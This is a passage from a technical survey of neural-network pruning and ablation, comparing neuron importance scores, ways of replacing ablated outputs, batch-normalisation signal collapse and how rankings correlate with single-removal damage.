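The obstacle is size. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, avoid building the matrix. They push a perturbation of all the weights forward through the network, layer by layer, and obtain for each weight the sum of its second-order terms,

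$$\sum_j h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j ,$$

without replacing the Hessian by an approximation. They applied the method to convolutional networks and to a vision transformer.

The theorems they use to calculate these sums cover pairs of weights in different layers. This helps with dependencies between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, since removing either set makes the other useless. The sums leave out pairs within the same layer, such as the outgoing weights of A and A′, but including them would not identify copies as expendable. In the two-weight example, the pairwise term is as large as each weight's own term, so adding it would double the score of both copies. The doubled score is reasonable if both copies are about to be deleted, but an engineer who wants to keep one needs a score that changes after the other is deleted.

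### Activity and class information

Activation-based scores need only an ordinary run over some data. One example is the share of inputs for which a neuron outputs zero,

$$z_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[t_j(x_n) = 0\big],$$

with the neurons that are most often silent going first. Others use the average output, or the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a neuron responds to everything in much the same way. Qin and colleagues' ranking of language-model neurons, by how much their outputs change under input noise, belongs to the same family. These scores estimate neither standalone value nor single-removal damage. A neuron that is silent on 99% of images may be the one that recognises a rare class, and a neuron with a large constant output can be replaced by a bias.

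A common score for language models combines activity with weights. For the weight from neuron $p$ to neuron $j$ it is

$$s_{pj} = |w_{pj}|\,\|t_p\|_2 ,$$

where the norm is taken over the outputs of $p$ on a sample of text. It needs no gradients, which is a major saving in a model with billions of weights. The product is exactly the size of the change in neuron $j$'s input when that one connection is cut. In this sense it measures single-removal damage, but to the next layer's input, and that layer may or may not pass the change on to the prediction.

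Class selectivity compares a neuron's average output for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average output over all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Class selectivity ranges from 0 to 1 for outputs that are never negative. Both class selectivity and the mutual information that Amjad and colleagues used are closer to standalone value, because they concern what a neuron's output reveals about the class by itself. Neurons C and D of the exclusive-or pair both get 0. A highly selective neuron gets a high score even if its outgoing weights are all zero.

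### Credit traced back from the output

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient of a first-order score with an average along a path. The method starts from a neutral input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Neuron $j$ receives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_j}\,\frac{d t_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the class score. If every path from the input to the output passes through the layer, the credits of its neurons add up to the total change in $F$.

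Integrated gradients and an ordinary gradient score the neurons in $\min(1,\ t_A + t_{A'})$ differently. If both outputs rise steadily from 0 to 1, the class score reaches its limit halfway along the path. Up to that point each neuron contributes equally, so each gets a credit of 0.5, whereas the first-order score gave both 0. Integrated gradients divides the total among the neurons, as the Shapley value does, so it estimates neither a neuron's standalone value, which is 1 here, nor the damage from removing it alone, which is 0. It uses one path instead of all the orders in which neurons can be added, so the result depends on the choice of neutral input. It also needs many gradient computations per input.

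Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *NISP*, start from the second-to-last layer, whose outputs feed the classifier directly. They rank those outputs with a standard method for selecting features, and then pass the scores backwards:

$$s_p = \sum_j |w_{pj}|\, s_j ,$$

so a neuron's score is the sum of the scores of the neurons it feeds, weighted by the strength of the connections. One ranking and one backward pass cover the whole network. After retraining, a ResNet-56 pruned this way needed 43.61% less arithmetic with almost no loss of accuracy, against a 27.60% reduction for the filter norms of Li, Kadav and colleagues.

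The formula comes from an upper limit on how much removing a single neuron could change the important final outputs, so it can greatly overestimate the actual change. For example, two paths with weights of +3 and −3 may cancel completely, but the formula adds their absolute values to get 6. In the derivation, Yu and colleagues also replace each neuron's activity with one limit for the whole layer, so a neuron that never responds to anything can still score highly.

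### What identical neurons receive

We can compare these scores by splitting one neuron into two copies, each with the original incoming weights and half the original outgoing weights. The split doesn't change the network's outputs. The table gives each copy's score as a percentage of the original neuron's score, for this split and for a split into ten.

| Score | Each of two copies | Each of ten copies |
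|---|---|---|
| Norm of incoming weights | 100% | 100% |
| Activity, class selectivity | 100% | 100% |
| Weight times activation norm | 50% | 10% |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 10% |
| NISP | 50% | 10% |
| First-order Taylor (squared) | 25% | 1% |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 25% | 1% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon (outgoing weights) | about 0% | about 0% |

Exact copies of a neuron get the same value from any of these scores, but where the copies rank depends on the score. Norms, activity and selectivity keep all copies of a strong neuron near the top, so accuracy can stay level while top-first removal deletes them one after another. A Taylor score or Optimal Brain Damage may rank all ten copies of a vital neuron at the bottom, where pruning in one large step deletes them together. If accuracy stays level under top-first removal by one of these two scores, exact copies at the top of the list are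 a less likely explanation than they would be for a ranking by norm.

### Criteria that target redundancy

Merging handles copies directly. If A and A′ have equal outputs for every input, adding the outgoing weights of A′ to those of A and deleting A′ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the output of A′ is always $a$ times that of A plus a constant $b$, merging instead adds $a$ times the outgoing weights of A′ to those of A, and $b$ times the outgoing weights of A′ to the next layer's biases. Real neurons match only approximately, so merging causes some error. A search for similar pairs also misses redundancy in larger groups. For example, a neuron whose output is always the sum of two others is completely replaceable but may not closely resemble either.

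Another approach is to choose the neurons to keep as a set. The method builds a matrix $K$ of similarities between neurons, with 1 on the diagonal, and looks for a subset whose submatrix has a large determinant. For two neurons with similarity $r$, the determinant is $1 - r^2$, which is 1 for unrelated neurons and 0 for identical ones. Any set containing both A and its duplicate A′ therefore gets 0. Neurons that carry only noise can also score well because they are dissimilar, so the matrix has to include a measure of usefulness too.

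Geometric-median pruning works on the filters' weights. The geometric median of a layer is the point with the smallest total distance to all its filters. The method removes the filters closest to that point, on the reasoning that they resemble the others and can be replaced by them. A cheaper version removes the filters with the smallest total distance to the rest,

$$\sum_k \|w_k - w_j\|_2 .$$

A filter's total distance to the other filters in its layer is a weak detector of copies. If two identical filters lie far from the centre of a layer of 512, the zero distance between them is only one of the 511 distances in each total, so both still rank near the top.

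In practice, the geometric median method may select small filters rather than redundant ones. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) compared it with plain norms and found that the weights of trained filters are spread roughly symmetrically around zero. The geometric median therefore lies close to zero, and distance from it is almost the same as the $\ell_2$ norm. In one layer of VGG-16, the $\ell_1$ norm and the total-distance score selected the same eight filters to remove first. In a layer of ResNet-18, they agreed on seven out of eight.

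Redundancy can also guide the choice of layer. In *Investigating Channel Pruning through Structural Redundancy Reduction*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) quadrupled the number of filters in one layer of AlexNet or VGG-16. They then compared removing random filters from that layer with removing the filters with the lowest Taylor scores anywhere in the network. Random removal did better until 81% of the widened layer was gone in one case, and 95% in the other three. In unmodified networks, they removed filters from whichever layer had the most filters. This beat the network-wide Taylor ranking in AlexNet even when they chose filters within the layer at random, but in VGG-16, trained on bird photographs, it did so only when they chose them by Taylor score.

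Li, Wang and colleagues use "redundancy" to mean the number of filters in a layer. Their supporting proof assumes that few pairs of filters make correlated contributions, so the layer's surplus comes from having many filters rather than duplicate ones. They also retrained briefly after every pruning step, so the remaining filters could have adjusted to compensate for those removed. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of filter, but it doesn't show that the removed filters had copies.

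A recent proposal defines redundancy by relations between neurons. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, records each neuron's summed input and its output over a sample of data, and standardises both records. He then builds two graphs of the layer, linking neurons with similar inputs in one and neurons with similar outputs in the other. If $x$ assigns a number to each neuron, the quotient

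$$R(x) = \frac{x^\top L_{\text{in}}\,x}{x^\top L_{\text{out}}\,x}$$

compares how much those numbers differ across the links of the two graphs, where $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are matrices that encode the links. The assignments with the largest quotients show where the pattern of similarity changed most. A neuron scores highly if it lies far from its input-side neighbours along those directions, and Wang treats low scorers as redundant.

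This score ignores outgoing weights, so a neuron that the next layer doesn't use can rank high. A ReLU neuron whose input is always positive outputs that input unchanged, and a group of such neurons can score low however much the network depends on them. In LeNet-5, however, ablating high-scored groups reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than ablating low-scored groups. This links the score to the damage caused by ablation, but Wang did not test whether neurons duplicated each other.

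Wang also pruned two small language models and retrained them to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. TinyLlama lost 53% of its parameters, and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.7%. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 43.5% of its parameters, and its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. He reports no comparison with weight norms, Taylor scores or random removal, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the spectral score.

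### Agreement between criteria

Several pruning criteria can pick the same neurons without those neurons being important, because the criteria may all measure the same property. Huang and colleagues found that, within a layer, the rank correlation between the two norms and the two geometric-median scores was above 0.9 in most of the layers they examined, where 1 means identical order. They also proved that the rankings must converge as filters get larger, provided the weights follow a roughly normal distribution centred on zero. The four scores agree because they all measure the magnitude of a filter's weights, so if magnitude is a poor measure of importance, all four will misrank neurons.

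Agreement between different families of criteria would be more informative, but it is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues compared norms, Taylor scores, batch-normalisation parameters and activation scores. In some layers the Taylor and batch-normalisation rankings nearly matched the norm rankings. In others most of the criteria disagreed strongly, so that the same filter ranked as important under one criterion and redundant under another.

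Even the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms no longer agree when filters from all layers are ranked together. For weights of a given typical size, the $\ell_1$ norm grows in proportion to the number of weights in a filter, while the $\ell_2$ norm grows with the square root of that number. The two norms therefore order the filters differently in VGG-16, whose layers have filters of different sizes. In ResNet-56, the filters in the first stage have much smaller norms than those deeper in the network, so a network-wide ranking prunes that stage first, mainly because of differences between layers rather than properties of the individual filters.

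Scores within a layer can also be too close together to separate filters. Huang and colleagues measure this by dividing the variance of the scores by their mean, and conclude that $\ell_2$ norms in VGG-16 are too close while $\ell_1$ norms are not. But that ratio changes if every score is multiplied by the same number, so it is not a fair way to compare the two norms. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes the problem. If weights are normally distributed, as Huang and colleagues assume, this gives about $0.76/\sqrt{d}$ for the $\ell_1$ norm and $0.71/\sqrt{d}$ for the $\ell_2$ norm, where $d$ is the number of weights in a filter. For a filter with 2,304 weights, a common size, both are roughly 1.5%, so under this assumption neither norm separates such filters well.

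Huang and colleagues then tested whether filters with nearly equal scores are interchangeable. They took a VGG-16 whose filters had similar $\ell_2$ norms, removed a random 10% of the filters from each layer, retrained the network, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy ranged from 71.41% to 72.65%. They take the spread as a sign that the score doesn't represent importance, although some of it may come from the randomness of retraining.

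## How the method of removal and the measure of damage change the answer

Researchers can silence the same neuron in the same network and report very different damage, depending on whether they replace its output with zero or with its average, and whether they count wrong answers or measure how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. These choices affect how long accuracy stays level when researchers remove the highest-ranked neurons first, regardless of how good the ranking is.

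### What replaces the neuron's output

Ablation replaces a neuron's output with another number, because the next layer's sums include a term for every neuron. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly drawn input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

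Suppose a neuron outputs 9, 10 or 14 equally often, and the network subtracts 10 from this number to get its final output. The intact network then outputs −1, 0 or 4. Damage here is the average absolute difference between the ablated and intact networks' outputs.

| Substitute | Value supplied | Final output | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 11.0 |
| Resample | 9, 10 or 14 at random | −1, 0 or 4 at random | 2.2 |
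| Mean | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 | 1.7 |

None of the four substitutes carries any information about the current input, so all four remove the same information and differ only in what they put in its place. Li and Janson call the loss of information deletion, and they use spoofing for the effect of giving later layers false or impossible information. Spoofing accounts for at least 9.3 of the 11 points of damage under zero ablation, since a constant of 10 removes just as much information but does only 1.7 points of damage.

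Optimal ablation always gives the lowest damage of the four methods, provided the constant is chosen and the damage measured with the same loss and inputs. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the neuron fixed at $a$. Optimal ablation gives the minimum of $g$. Zero ablation gives a loss of $g(0)$, mean ablation gives $g$ at the neuron's mean activation, and resample ablation gives an average of $g$ over the values drawn, so none of them can give a loss below that minimum.

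The gap is also large in a real model. Li and Janson ablated parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, while it completed sentences in which the right answer is one of two names. The parts were attention heads, which move information between words, and whole feed-forward blocks, both much larger than single neurons. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The ranking of the parts also changed with the method. For comparison, Li and Janson also ranked the parts by replacing each one's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. This ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the optimal-ablation ranking but only 0.590 with the zero-ablation ranking.

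### How each substitute can mislead

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A neuron stuck at 11 on every input carries no information, yet in the example above zeroing it would do 11 points of damage, while mean ablation would do none. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. Which figure is right depends on the purpose. Mean ablation understates the damage if an engineer simply deletes the neuron, but the engineer can avoid the extra damage by adding the neuron's average contribution to the next layer's biases.

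Mean ablation can also do more harm than zero ablation. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, and the final output again depends directly on it. Zeroing the neuron changes the output by 1 point on average. Fixing it at its mean, which is 1, changes the output by 1.8 points on average, because the output is now wrong on every input instead of one in ten. ReLU neurons often output 0 on most inputs, so this case is realistic. The measured damage also depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. If both the reference set and the test set are dog photographs, the mean still carries information about dogs, and the damage looks smaller than it should.

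Resampling can make the network treat one input as another, which overstates the damage. In a single run it can also show no damage, since the random substitute may equal the original, as it does a third of the time in the example. Optimal ablation can understate the damage when many neurons are removed at once. Each fitted constant shifts the sums in the next layer, so fitting many of them amounts to a limited retraining of that layer's biases.

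The value substituted for removed components also affects how many must be kept to preserve performance. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that the final submodel needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation, because zero ablation was so aggressive. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested how well a chosen part of GPT-2 reproduces the whole model's behaviour when the rest is ablated. The part scored lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and its score under mean ablation rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

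The choice of what replaces a neuron's output sometimes makes little difference. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they ablated the top 0.1% of neurons, ranked by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. They mainly replaced each neuron's output with its output on an altered version of the problem, but using its mean output or zero gave similar results.

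An ablation can also miss its target. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's attention heads in a shared step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found existing code that was meant to zero one head but acted after this step, erasing a slice of all the heads' mixed output. The damage scores from this code and from a corrected version had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. An error like this would look the same as a faulty importance score.

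### Zeroing many neurons at once

Zeroing half the neurons in a layer changes the size of the signal as well as its content. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 independent inputs, each with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. With 50 inputs zeroed, the mean falls to 10, but the standard deviation falls only to about 3.5, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. Multiplying the remaining sum by a single factor therefore can't restore both the mean and the standard deviation.

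Batch normalisation can make this much worse, because it standardises the sum $x$ with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ stored from the intact network:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta.$$

With a learned scale of $\gamma = 1$, a learned shift of $\beta = 0$ and a ReLU afterwards, the neuron initially responds whenever the sum exceeds 20, which is about half the time. After the removal, 20 is almost three standard deviations above the new mean, so the neuron responds to about 0.2% of inputs. Recomputing $\mu$ and $v$ on the damaged network brings the rate back to about half, but it doesn't restore the lost information, so the new sum's correlation with the old one is still 0.71.

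Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, show how the shrinkage builds up with depth. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance it receives, 25 layers keep about 7%, and the last layers give nearly the same output for every input. In a small ResNet with 90% of its weights removed, more than 99.4% of test images ended up in one class. They re-estimated the stored means and variances on 6,400 training images and changed no weights. In the image classifier MobileNet, pruned of the smallest 80% of its weights, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 0.11% to 43.37%. The intact network reaches 71.96%. In the larger ResNeXt-101, accuracy rose from under 4.1% to 78.9%.

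They removed small weights, not neurons, but removing neurons shrinks the sums in the same way. Outdated statistics accounted for well over half of the accuracy MobileNet lost when the smallest 80% of its weights were removed. Without the correction, those weights would have seemed indispensable. The same problem could make a ranking by size look better than it is when the largest filters are removed first. Removing them shrinks the signal the most, so accuracy may drop quickly even if those filters carry no special information.

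Saikumar and Varghese also tested whether second-order criteria work well because they choose better weights to remove. When these methods removed weights without adjusting the rest, they beat selection by size by at most 2 percentage points. Most of their advantage came from adjusting the remaining weights.

Layer normalisation, which is standard in language models, computes its mean and spread separately for each input, so it has no stored statistics to go out of date. When a large contribution is removed, it still changes the balance among the surviving signals, because they all grow in relative size.

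### Strengthening what remains

Another way to restore the signal is to enlarge the surviving weights. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, compared several versions of this on image classifiers after removing the smallest weights. In a ResNet-50 with 70% of its weights removed, re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10.87% to 88.58%, compared with 93.33% for the intact network. With 90% removed, re-estimation reached only 28.0%, and multiplying each layer by a single factor before re-estimation raised this to 41.0%.

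A single factor per layer treats healthy and nearly dead filters alike, and can amplify noise. Zhan and colleagues therefore gave each filter its own factor,

$$1 + \frac{v_p}{v_p+\lambda}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_d}{v_p}} - 1\right),$$

where $v_d$ and $v_p$ are the variances of its output before and after pruning, and $\lambda$ is the median of $v_p$ in the layer. If $\lambda = 1$, a filter whose variance fell from 4 to 1 gets a factor of 1.5. One whose variance fell from 4 to 0.01 gets about 1.2, although matching its old variance would take a factor of 20. This version reached 55.6%. In VGG-16, however, both kinds of rescaling did worse than re-estimation alone at the same level of pruning.

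The scale of the surviving weights matters even more in a recurrent network, because the network feeds its own activity back into itself at every step and an error in scale can grow over time. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) pruned connections in networks trained on eight cognitive tasks and did not retrain the networks afterwards. Their rule keeps each connection with a probability $p$ and divides its weight by $p$ if it survives. A connection of strength 0.6 with $p = 0.25$ survives one time in four with strength 2.4, so its average strength stays 0.6. The probability is higher for strong connections. For positive connections, it is lower if the two neurons fluctuate together, since other paths may already link them.

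The table gives the average share of the original task performance that remained as Senthil and Chaudhuri removed between 10% and 80% of the connections.

| Pruning rule | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Keep at random with probability $p$, divide by $p$ | 0.862 |
| The same, with no weight enlarged more than 3.7 times | 0.889 |
| Use $p$ as a fixed ranking, no strengthening | 0.748 |
| Keep the largest weights, no strengthening | 0.688 |
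| Keep the largest weights, scale all to restore the total weight | 0.352 |
| Keep the largest weights, divide all by the fraction kept | 0.081 |

Scaling all the remaining connections by one factor did far more harm than leaving them alone, so restoring the overall drive cannot explain why the first rule works. Senthil and Chaudhuri suggest that this rule handles duplicates better, because random selection keeps a few members of a group of interchangeable connections and strengthens them to replace the rest, whereas a fixed cut-off would delete the whole group. This is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the connections were interchangeable, and the rule also gave good results when $p$ depended only on the size of the weight.

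The cap of 3.7 helped because, without it, a few connections with tiny probabilities became enormous. With 70% of connections removed, the largest multiplier in each network averaged 872, and large multipliers can make a recurrent network unstable.

### A level curve without duplicates

Accuracy can stay level even when every neuron contributes something unique. Suppose a network's output margin is 10 on every test image, with 100 neurons each contributing 0.1. Each neuron detects a different detail, and none can replace another. In a two-class network, a margin of $m$ gives the right class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

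| Neurons removed | Margin | Probability of the right class | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 100% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 100% |
| 90 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 100% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.64 | 100% |

Removing 50 of the 100 neurons cuts the margin from 10 points to 5 and flips no prediction. Either half alone would classify every image correctly, so a test that keeps only the top neurons and then only the remainder would indicate redundancy if it measured accuracy. The same test would indicate that the function is spread across the neurons if it measured margin, because each half supplies 5 of the 10 points. If the neurons were exact duplicates and either copy were enough, the margin would stay flat until the second copy was removed.

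Real images have different margins. If each removal subtracts 0.1 from every margin, the accuracy lost after $k$ removals is the share of images that the intact network classified correctly with a margin below $0.1k$. The length of the level stretch then depends on how many images had small margins in the intact network, so it doesn't show whether the removed neurons had copies.

In language models, the probability of the correct word serves the same purpose as the margin. On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of items right, with a typical probability of about 0.44 for the correct word. Zeroing one of the five most important heads cut that probability by about a third on average. Accuracy can miss such a change, as in the capital-of-France example. It also can't reveal damage on a task the model already fails completely, such as an arithmetic task on which it got 0%.

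Removal curves should therefore show loss or margin alongside accuracy. In the table above, the loss grows about 150-fold over the first 50 removals but still looks flat on a linear axis, so the margin is easier to read. Neither should replace accuracy, because both depend on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any predictions, so margins are best given as a fraction of the intact network's margin. Zeroing many neurons can also shrink the scores and raise the loss without changing the order of the classes.

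### Damage that average accuracy hides

Average accuracy also hides damage that falls on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) zeroed single filters in AlexNet, an early image network, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a filter in the fifth convolutional layer that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing all ability to recognise one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

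Removing any single filter from that layer changed overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the filters, it reduced at least one class's accuracy by over 10%. The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some drop by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of filters, one at a time. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class, which suggests that the specialisation belongs to individual filters.

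Zhou and colleagues then removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, removing five filters cut accuracy on the target class by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%. Removing random filters made a negligible difference. The sharp fall is partly due to the procedure, which selects filters for the damage their removal does. Some of it may also be noise if they used the same 200 images per class to choose the filters and to test the result. They report the small change in overall accuracy only for single filters, so their results don't show that overall accuracy stays intact when ten are removed.

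*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some neurons matter for most classes, others only for particular ones, and some not at all. In the language models that Han and colleagues studied, removing the top neurons for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in the other domains by less than 0.5%. Those neurons would therefore look dispensable on a benchmark made up mostly of reasoning problems.

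Overall accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If removing neurons breaks 50 correct answers in a test of 1,000 questions and fixes 50 wrong ones, 100 answers have changed with no effect on accuracy. If exact duplicates fully replaced the removed neurons, every answer would stay the same, so counting changed answers helps distinguish this kind of redundancy from damage hidden by offsetting gains.

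Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, counted such changes in two older types of language network, BERT and BiLSTM. They trained 30 copies of each pruned and unpruned version and took the majority answer of each group. In one test, they pruned BERT's smallest weights in several rounds, with further training after each. The majority answers of the pruned and unpruned copies differed on 3% of film reviews when 20% of the weights were gone, and on 10% when half were gone. For most methods, pruning up to half of the weights had only a modest effect on average accuracy. The texts on which the majorities disagreed tended to be longer and more complex.

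Accuracy fell much further on the disputed examples than on the whole test set. This is partly true by definition, because the majority's accuracy can change only on examples where the majority answer changed. The figures show that two networks with similar average accuracy can differ on a noticeable share of individual cases. They don't show the immediate effect of removing weights, because the networks were trained further.

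## Comparing rankings with the damage from removing one unit at a time

One direct test of an importance score is to compare it with the damage caused by removing each neuron. The experimenter silences one neuron, records the change in loss or accuracy, and restores the neuron before silencing the next. A rank correlation then compares the neurons' order by score with their order by damage. Spearman's correlation, the usual choice, is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

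This comparison measures how well the score predicts single-removal damage, which may differ from how well it reflects function. In the three-neuron layer, A and its copy A′ each have a standalone value of 30 and a single-removal damage of 0, while B has 10 for both. The correlation between standalone value and damage is −1. If A′ is permanently deleted, the damage from removing A rises to 30 and the correlation becomes +1, although the standalone values of A and B are correct in both cases.

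Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that redundancy can make single removals misleading in real networks too.

Duplication can explain why removing a high-scoring neuron does no damage. It can't explain why removing a neuron with a score near zero does serious harm, so that result is better evidence that the score leaves something out. Judging these cases requires the actual sizes of the scores and the damage, because ranks alone can mislead. For example, B ranks last by standalone value and first by damage, yet its score of 10 is exactly right.

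### Weight norms and Taylor scores

Molchanov and colleagues ran this test on three ImageNet classifiers. They set one filter at a time to zero, took the squared change in loss as the filter's true importance, and compared it with several scores, using a few thousand images. The table gives Spearman correlations for their first-order Taylor score and for the $\ell_2$ norm of the filter's weights. "Within layers" is the average of the per-layer correlations.

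| Network | Taylor, whole network | Taylor, within layers | Norm, whole network | Norm, within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.587 | 0.651 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.300 | 0.737 |

The Taylor score predicts the damage well everywhere. The norm does worse, and the gap depends on which filters are compared. In DenseNet-201, the norm ranks filters within a single layer fairly well and fails mainly when comparing filters from different layers. In VGG11-BN, it does better across the whole network than within single layers.

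How well the Taylor score correlates with damage also depends on where in the network it is computed. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation across all layers was 0.924 when Molchanov and colleagues computed the score after batch normalisation, but 0.295 when they computed it before. The plain norm had a correlation of 0.861 in the same network.

Molchanov and colleagues conclude that magnitude represents importance poorly, which follows if importance means the damage from removing one filter. The correlations don't show whether the norm misjudged the filters' function. Duplicated filters can have high norms even though removing one does little damage, which would lower the correlation between norm and damage. The Taylor scores of duplicated filters fall along with the damage, so the correlation between Taylor score and damage can stay high. A correlation near 1 therefore doesn't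 rule out extensive duplication.

Even a perfect correlation with the damage from removing one unit at a time doesn't make a ranking good for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues also pruned the ResNet-18 by the measured damage itself, without retraining. Ranking the units once, which matches the initial damage exactly, did clearly worse than measuring the damage again and updating the ranking after each step.

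Optimal Brain Damage pruned this network poorly, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.901 with the damage from removing one filter at a time. The correlation used squared scores, so a large negative score counted as high importance. Pruning used the signed scores, as the original method prescribes, so the filters with large negative scores were removed first.

### Brute force against estimates

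Sharma and colleagues also treated measured damage as the ground truth, but compared pruning curves instead of correlations. In a network of 100 neurons trained to compute the cosine function, they re-ranked the neurons after every removal. Using brute-force scoring, they could remove about 90% of the neurons with little or no rise in error. The first-order estimate made reasonable choices up to about the 40th neuron, and the second-order estimate continued to do so past the 50th. On handwritten digits, the second-order estimate was consistently better than the first-order estimate, but both were less reliable than brute force.

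Sharma and colleagues investigated why the estimates failed by multiplying each neuron's output by a factor that ran from 0 to well above 1 and plotting the error. A factor of 1 leaves the network intact, and a factor of 0 removes the neuron. The first-order estimate extends the slope at 1 in a straight line to 0, and the second-order estimate extends a parabola. Many of the actual error curves matched neither the line nor the parabola.

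For some neurons the curve was flat, and even quadrupling the output had no effect. Sharma and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned to ignore these neurons. But the curve can also be flat because a duplicate neuron is enough to keep the class score at its limit.

Molchanov and colleagues got much better results from Taylor scores on a small network. In a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, Taylor pruning removed nearly as many neurons as brute force before the loss reached a set limit, while pruning by norm did no better than random removal. The results probably disagree partly because Molchanov and colleagues squared the estimate on each small batch before averaging, which keeps it from shrinking toward zero as training converges. The networks also differed, since Sharma and colleagues used sigmoid activations instead of ReLU.

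### Class selectivity and single removals

The best-known use of this design concerns class selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, zeroed single neurons in a digit classifier, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. (They chose zero because the mean did more damage when they compared the two on CIFAR-10.)

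In the digit classifier, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network there was no evidence that selective filters mattered more, and mutual information predicted damage no better than selectivity did.

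Duplication could explain why removing some selective neurons did no damage, but not why removing some unselective ones did a lot. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, the neurons critical to the computation were just as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones. This is evidence that selectivity misses something the network needs, such as information about several classes at once, or a signal that is useful only in combination with others.

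In a summary of its work for a general audience, DeepMind (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" may be more interpretable but are not more important. That is true if importance is measured by the damage from removing one neuron at a time, but each of five interchangeable cat neurons would look unimportant in this test.

In an appendix, Morcos and colleagues make the narrower claim that some neurons do matter more than others and that another measure may predict which. They compared selectivity with the $\ell_1$ norm of the filter weights, which they took to be a good predictor of damage, and found no correlation on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-10. This is weak support, because the norm's own correlation with damage varies widely between networks.

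### Networks that memorise

A second experiment in the same work tested how much a network relies on "single directions" (the activity of one neuron or of one weighted combination of neurons). Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a network could only get the shuffled examples right by memorising them. They then removed neurons cumulatively in random order and tracked accuracy on the training set, because a network trained on random labels learns nothing that applies to new examples.

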